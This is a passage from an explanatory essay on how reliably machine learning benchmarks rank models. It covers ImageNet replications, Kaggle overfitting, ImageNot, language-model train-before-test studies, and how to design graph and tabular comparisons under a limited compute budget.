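so a lead of 2 points on the old images became about 2.2 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. This doesn't rule out overfitting that cost every model the same number of points, but such overfitting would not affect the ranking.

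The remaining explanation is the images themselves. For each image, Recht and colleagues asked at least ten paid workers whether it showed the intended class. When they built a test set from the images that the most workers accepted, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. When they chose images to match the original set's acceptance rates, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, also found that models trained on ImageNet did much worse on a version of ImageNet whose images were selected by their captions alone. They argue that selecting by the image itself filled ImageNet with stereotypical examples.

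Recht and colleagues also give a simple model of how scores can fall without changing the order. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

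$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)
$$

Harder images raise $\mu$ and lower every score, but the classifier with more skill always stays ahead. This is meant as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that a single number describes each classifier. That assumption fails when one GNN does better on homophilous graphs and another does better on heterophilous ones.

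### Overfitting in Kaggle competitions

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for adaptive overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but only the private part decides the winner. Comparing the two scores therefore measures overfitting without the change in data source that complicated the ImageNet study.

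The scores matched closely in most competitions, including one with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit, differences were usually below one percentage point.

Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had noticeably higher public scores than private ones. One had not split its test set properly at random. Three others had only 90 to 209 examples in the public or private part. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

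The study did not examine changes in rank, because many contestants had almost the same score and chance alone would reorder them. Its results are therefore good evidence that reusing the test data did not inflate the scores much, but not that the exact order of the leading contestants was right.

### Why models that make the same mistakes are easier to rank

Large test sets reduce noise, and image classifiers have the further advantage that they tend to be right and wrong about the same images. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong about 85 per cent of the images, whereas models with the same accuracies and independent errors would have agreed on only 62 per cent. All 66 models were right about 27.8 per cent of the images, and all were wrong about 4.7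 per cent.

Shared mistakes make comparisons more precise because they cancel out of the gap between two models. If exactly one of two models is right on 15 per cent of 50,000 images and their accuracies are close, the formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of about

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{50{,}000}} \;\approx\; 0.0017
$$

or 0.17 percentage points. With independent errors, it would be 0.28 points. A lead of one point is nearly six standard errors in the first case, so another sample of images would be very unlikely to reverse it.

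Similarity between models also slows adaptive overfitting. Researchers overfit to the test set when they select a model for a score that is partly luck, for instance because the set happens to contain many images that the model gets right. If other models get the same images right, their scores rise too, so selecting the best model adds little overfitting.

Mania and colleagues turned this argument into mathematical guarantees. Suppose researchers choose a set of models before seeing any test results, and each model has a true accuracy of 75.6 per cent. A standard calculation shows that, with 95 per cent probability, 50,000 test images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 such models to within one percentage point. Taking the models' similarity into account raises the number of models about fourfold.

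Scores can become more biased when researchers use earlier test results to design new models. In the worst case, testing $k$ models on $n$ examples can bias a score by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Leaving out constant factors, 500 models could produce a bias of 10 points on 50,000 images, and ten models could produce the same bias on 1,000. The new ImageNet test set showed no sign of a bias this large. Similarity is one plausible reason, and another is that researchers don't try to exploit the test set as aggressively as the worst case assumes.

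### What small graph datasets lack

The table compares ImageNet with the Planetoid split of Cora. Its third row assumes that one model is right and the other wrong on 15 per cent of the test examples in each benchmark.

| | ImageNet | Cora (Planetoid split) |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Training examples | about 1,000,000 | 140 |
| Standard error of a small gap | 0.17 points | 1.2 points |
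| Example of a gap | PNASNet leads AlexNet by 26.4 points | GAT leads the GCN by 0.9 points |

Some of the gaps in the last row are harder tests than others. AlexNet dates from 2012, so PNASNet and NASNet, whose order did change, would be a fairer counterpart to GAT and the GCN. Cora can also separate models that are far apart, such as max-pool GraphSAGE and GAT. But a one-point gap that could be measured reliably on ImageNet is too small to distinguish from noise on Cora.

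GNNs may well share many of their mistakes because they all mix information from the same neighbours. Shared mistakes would help rankings hold on new data, but they cannot make up for having so few test nodes, especially as linked nodes are not independent.

The number of training examples also matters, because it affects how much a model's accuracy changes when a different training set is drawn. Recht et al. and Mania et al. tested models trained on one fixed training set, so they did not measure this effect. It is probably small with about a million training images, but with 60 labelled nodes on PubMed, it was large enough to move the GCN's accuracy by several points.

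Small datasets like Cora are more typical than large ones like ImageNet. Eve and colleagues looked at the most popular fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public collection, and found that more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples in total.

### A dataset designed to differ from ImageNet

The new test sets resembled the old ones, so they could not show whether the ranking depends on ImageNet's particular mix of images and classes. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether the same architectures would have won if the field had used a very different dataset. They built one with the size of ImageNet, 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, but changed almost everything else:

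- *Classes*: they excluded every class in ImageNet and chose largely unrelated ones, whereas ImageNet has 147 categories of dogs alone.
- *Source*: the images came from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images from the web, instead of from Flickr.
- *Labels*: software matched each image's caption to the definition of a class, and nobody checked the result, so many labels are wrong.

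A neural network could tell which of the two datasets an image came from with 97 per cent accuracy.

Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known architectures, from AlexNet to recent networks such as ConvNeXt, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. They already knew how the architectures ranked on ImageNet and could have kept tuning until they reproduced that ranking. To prevent this, they fixed the same tuning budget for every architecture in advance and allowed a wider search only if a model failed to train.

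The nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower, at about 40 to 60 per cent instead of 57 to 85, but the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across the nine, the correlation between the two datasets in accuracy relative to AlexNet was 0.99.

This is strong evidence that the large advances in image classification did not depend on ImageNet's classes, its photographs or its clean labels. It is weaker evidence about small advances, because the nine architectures were chosen for their influence and most are far apart in accuracy. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on the smaller CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped.

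ImageNot also keeps ImageNet's scale and its task of naming what a picture shows. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work in which models trained from scratch on smaller, older image datasets did not keep their ImageNet order as closely. Large scale may therefore be one condition for a stable ranking, and most graph datasets are too small to meet it.

### Language models prepare differently for the same test

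With ImageNet, everyone trains on the same images. Developers of language models test on the same questions but choose their own training data, which they often keep secret. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that many developers now include material that resembles the benchmark tasks. The test questions stay out of the training data, so this isn't cheating. But a model can then beat a better one because it was trained more on that kind of question.

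In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same preparation for each benchmark. They tested 61 models, with up to 14 billion weights each, on 24 benchmarks in areas such as common sense, mathematics and medicine. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they trained it for five passes over that benchmark's training examples. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

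The extra training raised the average Kendall correlation between the rankings on two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the share of model pairs they put in the same order rose from about 76 per cent to 88 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.55 before the extra training, compared with 0.84 after it.

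The extra training might create the agreement by making the models more alike. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models, before the extra training, predicted text from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and a collection of scientific papers, all dating from 2025, after the models' release. For models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), ranking the models by this measure gave an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after the extra training. So the extra training seems to reveal a difference that already existed. For instruction-tuned models, the correlation was only 0.51.

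The higher agreement may still overstate how well rankings hold. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and large models tend to beat small ones on almost every task once both have had the same extra training. Agreement might be much lower among models of similar size, which are usually the ones a developer has to choose between. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during the extra training, such as too many models failing to improve. The extra training also used the same procedure for every model, which may suit some models better than others.

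A ranking after training shows which model is the best starting point for someone who plans to adapt it. Someone who will use a model as it comes needs the ordinary ranking, because earlier practice is a real advantage for them. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both rankings.

Their method needs training examples, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to train the model, which some companies do not readily give. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training examples by adapting each model with reinforcement learning at test time. This adaptation also made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, much more alike.

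Giving every model the same tuning before the test could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats a leaderboard as a game in which each developer decides how much to train for the test. With ordinary testing, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing how much it trains. With equal tuning, under mild conditions, the game has exactly one stable outcome, in which the models rank in order of their underlying quality.

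In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2026) concludes from this research that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, not their scores. The image studies support this, since scores fell by more than ten points on new data while the order of the models held. But a ranking can be stable even if the benchmark doesn't measure what it is meant to measure.

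### Does agreement show that benchmarks are valid?

Two benchmarks may agree because both measure the ability that researchers care about, or because both have the same flaw. Let $a_i$ be model $i$'s level of the intended ability and $c_i$ its skill at exploiting some flaw in the data. Its score on benchmark $j$ is then

$$
s_{ij} \;=\; \lambda_j\, a_i + \kappa_j\, c_i + \text{noise}
$$

where $\lambda_j$ and $\kappa_j$ say how much each matters on that benchmark. If $a$ and $c$ are unrelated, the noise is independent, and everything except the noise is scaled to have variance 1, the correlation between the scores on benchmarks 1 and 2 is

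$$
\lambda_1\lambda_2 + \kappa_1\kappa_2
$$

Two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.81 if both measure mostly the ability ($\lambda = 0.9$, $\kappa = 0$) or if both measure mostly the flaw ($\lambda = 0$, $\kappa = 0.9$). A third benchmark that measures the ability but lacks the flaw can distinguish these cases. With $\lambda_3 = 0.9$ and $\kappa_3 = 0$, its correlation with each of the other two is 0.81 in the first case and zero in the second.

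A third benchmark with duplicate nodes would not show whether a ranking depends on them. The same plain neural network came second on both squirrel and chameleon until Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates. It would have kept that rank on new test nodes chosen in the original way.

ImageNot serves as a third benchmark for checking whether ImageNet's ranking depends on flaws that ImageNot lacks. If the ranking had mainly reflected skill at telling dog breeds apart, or accuracy on the stereotypical pictures that annotators choose, the order should have changed on ImageNot. The agreement between the two rankings is not evidence about the effect of features that both datasets share, such as giving each image a single correct label. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels, so a model can lose points for a reasonable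 answer.

The agreement between language benchmarks is harder to interpret. Most of the 24 are multiple-choice tests, so they could agree because they reward the same test-taking skill. But the benchmarks also agree with how well models predict ordinary text, a very different task, which counts against that explanation. After the extra training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86 per cent of the variance in the benchmark scores, up from 70 per cent. This factor rises with the amount of computation used to train a model, so it may largely reflect scale. Comparing models trained with about the same amount of computation would show how much agreement remains when scale doesn't vary.

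## How should a comparison be designed or judged on a limited budget?

Researchers can use a training run to try another seed, split, dataset or training pipeline. The best choice depends on what they want to claim, because the result is conditional on anything they hold fixed.

- If the claim is that one learning algorithm does better than another on a single data source, the seeds and splits have to vary.
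- If it is about a kind of task, the datasets have to vary too.
- If it is about use, the test data should come from a later period, or from people, devices or graphs that were absent from training.
- If it is about architectures, the training pipeline has to vary.

### Spending 200 paired runs

Suppose a researcher can afford 200 paired runs, each of which trains models A and B once on the same data. Suppose also that the gap between their scores varies with a standard deviation of 2 points between datasets, 1 point between splits of one dataset, and 0.5 points between seeds on one split. With $D$ datasets, $K$ splits of each and $R$ seeds per split, the standard error of the average gap is

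$$
\mathrm{SE} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{D} + \frac{1^2}{DK} + \frac{0.5^2}{DKR}}
$$

Extra seeds reduce only the last term, which is already small. For a claim about a single data source, the first term drops out and $D$ is 1.

| Design | Standard error for one data source | Standard error for datasets in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 1 split, 200 seeds | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 1 dataset, 100 splits, 2 seeds | 0.11 | 2.00 |
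| 20 datasets, 10 splits, 1 seed | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 200 datasets, 1 split, 1 seed | 1.12 | 0.16 |

The second design is the best of the four for drawing conclusions about one data source, but nearly the worst for drawing conclusions about datasets in general. An average lead of about 1 point across 20 datasets would be distinguishable from noise, while even a 4-point lead on one dataset might not hold on others.

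The calculation treats the splits as independent, although they all divide the same examples. Eve and colleagues discuss an approximation in which the correlation between results on two splits roughly equals the share of the data used for testing. If that share is a fifth, the standard error for one data source with 100 splits is about 0.46 instead of 0.11. That estimate is probably too high, since extra splits helped for longer in their experiments than the approximation predicts. The correction hardly matters for the design with 20 datasets, where the general standard error rises only from 0.45 to 0.46.

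Treating the datasets as independent is a more serious simplification. If the leads on every pair of the 20 datasets have a correlation of just 0.2, the general standard error more than doubles, to 0.98.

The assumed spreads roughly match those in real data. In the scores that Bazhenov and colleagues report for GraphLand's 14 datasets, with a random 10 per cent of the nodes used for training, GAT leads the GCN by an average of 2.3 points. The standard deviation of this lead between datasets is 3.5 points. These figures are rough because they mix accuracy with other measures. On most of the datasets, the standard deviation of each model's score between seeds was at most half a point.

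A new dataset also costs more than a new seed, since someone has to prepare it and tune the models on it. If this set-up costs as much as $c$ paired runs, the number of runs per dataset that gives the smallest general standard error for a fixed budget is

$$
m \;=\; \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\,\sqrt{c}
$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between datasets and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs on one dataset, with a new split and seed each time. Here $\tau$ is 2 and $\sigma$ is about 1.12. Even if the set-up costs as much as 50 runs, the best number is only about four runs per dataset. Ten would be best if it cost as much as 320.

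The budget usually allows some tuning as well. If the researcher with 20 datasets uses nine of the ten runs on each dataset to tune both models and only the last to test them, the general standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.51. This increase is small, and the tuning removes most of the doubt about whether B had good settings, although the result on any single dataset becomes much less certain.

### GraphBench

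Recent benchmarks make very different choices about what to vary.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Repeats on each dataset | Tuning | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphBench | 38, for graphs | One fixed split, 3 seeds | Small searches that differ between models and tasks | Later periods, larger graphs, other graph generators, or the same source |
| TabArena | 51, for tables | 9 or 30 random splits | Up to 200 random settings plus the default | Same source |
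| TabReD | 8, for tables | One split by time, 15 seeds | Automatic search for almost every model | Later period |

*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) prioritizes variety, covering seven kinds of problem, including predicting how much attention users of the social network Bluesky will get, estimating the efficiency of electronic circuits, and forecasting the weather. But many of its 38 datasets are similar. Twenty-one come from seven graph algorithms at three levels of difficulty. Three more record quotes, replies and reposts on Bluesky, so the finding that GNNs beat models that don't use links on all three is closer to one result than to three.

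In the algorithm tasks, a network has to reproduce the output of a standard algorithm, such as one that finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every node. The training graphs have 16 nodes and most of the test graphs have 128. Some or all of the test graphs also come from different random generators than the training graphs. Stoll and colleagues found "no clear overall best performing architecture" on these tasks. At medium difficulty, a graph Transformer beat GIN, a common GNN, on minimum spanning trees (an F1 score of 0.850 against 0.729), but GIN beat the Transformer at finding bridges, the links whose removal would split the graph (0.962 against 0.876).

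Some of the other changes in first place mean little. GatedGCN+, an older network with modern additions, came first on three of the seven tasks at medium difficulty, but each time it led by less than the runner-up's standard deviation over three seeds. Tuning may also have affected the ranking. On most of these tasks, the search space contained 48 combinations of settings for GIN and the Transformer, but only 18 for GatedGCN+ and the other enhanced networks.

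In the electronic circuit task, the models' ranking on small circuits was a poor guide to their ranking on larger ones. The enhanced networks had the lowest error on circuits with five components, but the Transformer had the lowest on circuits with seven and ten. Size may not be the only cause of the change, since there were 73,000 of the smallest circuits and only 6,000 of the largest.

Stoll and colleagues give a good reason for keeping one split on another task, predicting how long a program will take to solve a logic problem. Researchers in that field usually cross-validate because they have little data. The smallest version of the task in GraphBench has almost 70,000 problems, so a test set with a tenth of them is still large, and ten-fold cross-validation of neural networks would take a lot of computation. This argument wouldn't justify using a single split of Cora, which is much smaller.

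### TabArena and TabReD

TabArena is a public leaderboard for models of tabular data that its maintainers plan to keep updating. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images, and every dataset for which a random split would be unrealistic. They kept so few that the design with 200 datasets seems rarely possible, at least with good ones.

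They ran 16 models, with 30 splits for small datasets and nine for larger ones. They chose most models' settings by eight-fold cross-validation within each training set. This is strong evidence about average performance on small and medium-sized tables when future data resemble the past. It is not evidence about performance on data that change over time, because of how they chose the datasets.

The training pipeline still affected the order. With ordinary tuning, CatBoost, a decision-tree method, came first. When Erickson and colleagues combined the predictions of several configurations of each model, which is called *ensembling*, TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP moved ahead of CatBoost. TabM and RealMLP are neural networks, so the choice of pipeline determined whether a neural network or a decision-tree method came first.

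Replacing the inner cross-validation with a single validation set also changed the ranking in favour of models with built-in ensembling. Dataset size mattered too. TabPFNv2, a network pretrained for tabular data, beat related approaches by a wide margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it to handle.

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) tests for the changes over time that TabArena leaves out. It reviewed 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks. Of those without other faults, 53 might have changed over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a temporal split. *TabReD* therefore assembled eight industry datasets that include dates, on tasks such as predicting delivery times and loan defaults.

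To isolate the effect of time, one study made three temporal splits and three random splits of the same sizes, and trained four models on each split with 15 seeds. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on the temporal splits of six datasets. TabR, which bases its predictions on similar training examples, beat XGBoost on weather data with random splits but not with temporal ones. Three test periods were a clear improvement on a single cut-off date.

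TabR and a similar method, ModernNCA, looked strong on older benchmarks, but they had worse average ranks on TabReD than a plain neural network. That comparison alone can't show that time was the cause, because TabReD's tables also have far more columns, many of which may be redundant or noisy.

Part of the cause was the training pipeline. Rubachev and colleagues had used the newest data before the test period for validation, so the models trained on older examples. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) kept TabReD's test periods and changed only how the earlier data were split between training and validation. A random split improved the scores, most of all for methods like TabR, and moved the ranking closer to the usual one for data without changes over time.

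Random division gave unstable results, so Cai and Ye also designed a time-ordered division that shortened the delay between the training data and the test period. It performed about as well as random division and was more stable. To support a claim about practical use, researchers should therefore test on later data and also train the models as a user would. For example, a company that retrains its model every month would probably include the latest month's data.

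### When repeated training is too expensive

The time needed for 200 pairs of runs depends on the task. On GraphBench's electronic circuits, a run of an enhanced GNN takes 11 to 13 minutes, so 200 pairs would take about three and a half days on one graphics processor. On its large optimisation problems, a run takes 55 hours on average, so 200 pairs would take two and a half years.

If the runs take a lot of computing time and the claim is general, it makes sense to keep all the datasets and drop the repeated splits. The full TabArena study took about 15 years of computing time, and a smaller version, TabArena-Lite, keeps all 51 datasets but uses only one split of each. With the spreads assumed above, going from nine splits to one would raise the general standard error only from 0.29 to 0.32.

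Erickson and colleagues suggest that a new model deserves publication if it beats the others on at least one TabArena-Lite dataset. Such a win is weak evidence of a special strength, because if 17 equally good models competed on 51 datasets, each would come first on about three by luck. The new model's author should repeat the comparison on new splits of the datasets where the model won.

Reusing stored results can save half the runs or more. The TabArena team publishes its models' predictions, so researchers testing a new model only have to train that one. Both the data and the splits must match those used for the stored results. Erickson and colleagues often found that datasets with the same name and source had different preprocessing, columns or even prediction targets in different benchmarks.

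A researcher can also stop early, and Eve and colleagues show how to estimate from the first few splits whether more would help. They also mention an older method called *racing*, which drops a model from cross-validation once it is almost certainly worse than a rival.

Another way to save time is to train on less data. Rubachev and colleagues cut their dataset of grocery deliveries from 6.9 million rows to 224,000 to make tuning practical. TabPFNv2's success on small tables suggests that a ranking found this way may not hold for the full data.

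If the budget allows only one run per model, the researcher can still compare the two trained models on one large test set. That may be enough for someone choosing between finished products.

Testing a finished model on more data usually takes little compute. Stoll and colleagues trained networks on graphs of 16 nodes and tested them, without retraining, on graphs of up to 512 nodes. On minimum spanning trees, the Transformer led GIN by 26 F1 points at 128 nodes, but the two were level at 512. Each result comes from a single trained network, and GIN's scores on this task vary a lot between seeds, so the test is weak evidence about the architectures. It does show that the Transformer's large lead at one graph size did not carry over to another.

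### Appraising an invented paper

A hypothetical paper introduces a GNN, A, and concludes that it "outperforms" an older model, B. The authors tested both on five citation networks, each with one fixed Planetoid-style split. They used ten seeds and one training recipe, and the test nodes were present during training. A led B by 3.4, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.6 points on four of the networks and trailed by 1.4 on the fifth, for an average lead of 1.2 points.

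If the gap varies by 0.5 points between seeds, ten seeds give each of these leads a standard error of 0.16. All five differences, including B's win, would look highly significant. But if the gap also varies by 1 point between splits, the standard error for each data source rises to about 1.01. Only the two largest leads exceed twice that standard error, and the second barely does.

The five leads can be used to estimate A's average lead on citation networks in general. Their standard deviation is 1.8 points, so the average has a standard error of 0.8 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about -1.0 to 3.4. The interval includes zero, so even for this one kind of graph, the paper has not established that A is better on average. da Costa and Modenesi found the same problem with real networks, where many differences were significant over ten seeds but did not produce a consistent order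 across tasks.

The evidence supports a sentence like this one:

> With our training recipe and the test nodes visible during training, A scored higher than B on the fixed splits of four citation networks and lower on a fifth. New seeds would be unlikely to reverse any of these results.

The improvement that needs the least extra compute is to give each seed its own split. With the same 50 paired runs, this lowers the standard error for each network from 1.01 to about 0.35, and the results could then support claims about the five data sources instead of five particular splits.

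Repeating this experiment with a second recipe, for example one that gives both networks residual connections and normalisation, would take another 50 paired runs and show whether A's lead depends on the recipe.

The remaining 100 runs of a 200-run budget could go to the ten GraphLand datasets that have dates. Each dataset would get five paired runs in GraphLand's random setting and five in its temporal inductive setting, with four of each five used to tune the models and the fifth to test them. The random setting would extend the comparison beyond citation networks, and the temporal setting would show whether A's lead holds for nodes that arrive later.

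These runs could detect only a fairly large advantage. With the spreads assumed above, the standard error of the average lead in each setting would be 0.72, so a lead would have to exceed about 1.6 points to be significant. The true standard error would be larger because the ten datasets come from only seven graphs. One test run would be too few on tolokers-2, where some GNNs' scores varied by about ten points between seeds in the inductive setting. Authors with little computing time might leave out the two datasets that use the web graph, which has almost three million nodes.

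If the authors care only about citation networks, they can look for more of those instead of using GraphLand. If A's true average lead is 1.2 points and the spread stays at 1.8, they would need nearly 20 networks for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Limiting the claim to the five networks they already have would take much less work.

The same reasoning applies to real papers. In this table, each claim also assumes that A's lead is large compared with its standard error.

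| Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| One run of each model, one large test set | This trained A is better than this trained B on data like the test set. |
| Many seeds, one split | A's learning algorithm does better than B's on this split. |
| Many splits of one dataset, a new seed for each | A's algorithm does better on this data source, at this training size. |
| Many unrelated datasets of one kind, even with one split each | A's algorithm does better on average on datasets of this kind. |
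| Several later periods, or new groups or graphs, with realistic training | A's algorithm is likely to do better in use, if future changes resemble those tested. |
| Any of the above, repeated with several well-tuned pipelines | The advantage probably comes from A's architecture and not from one pipeline. |
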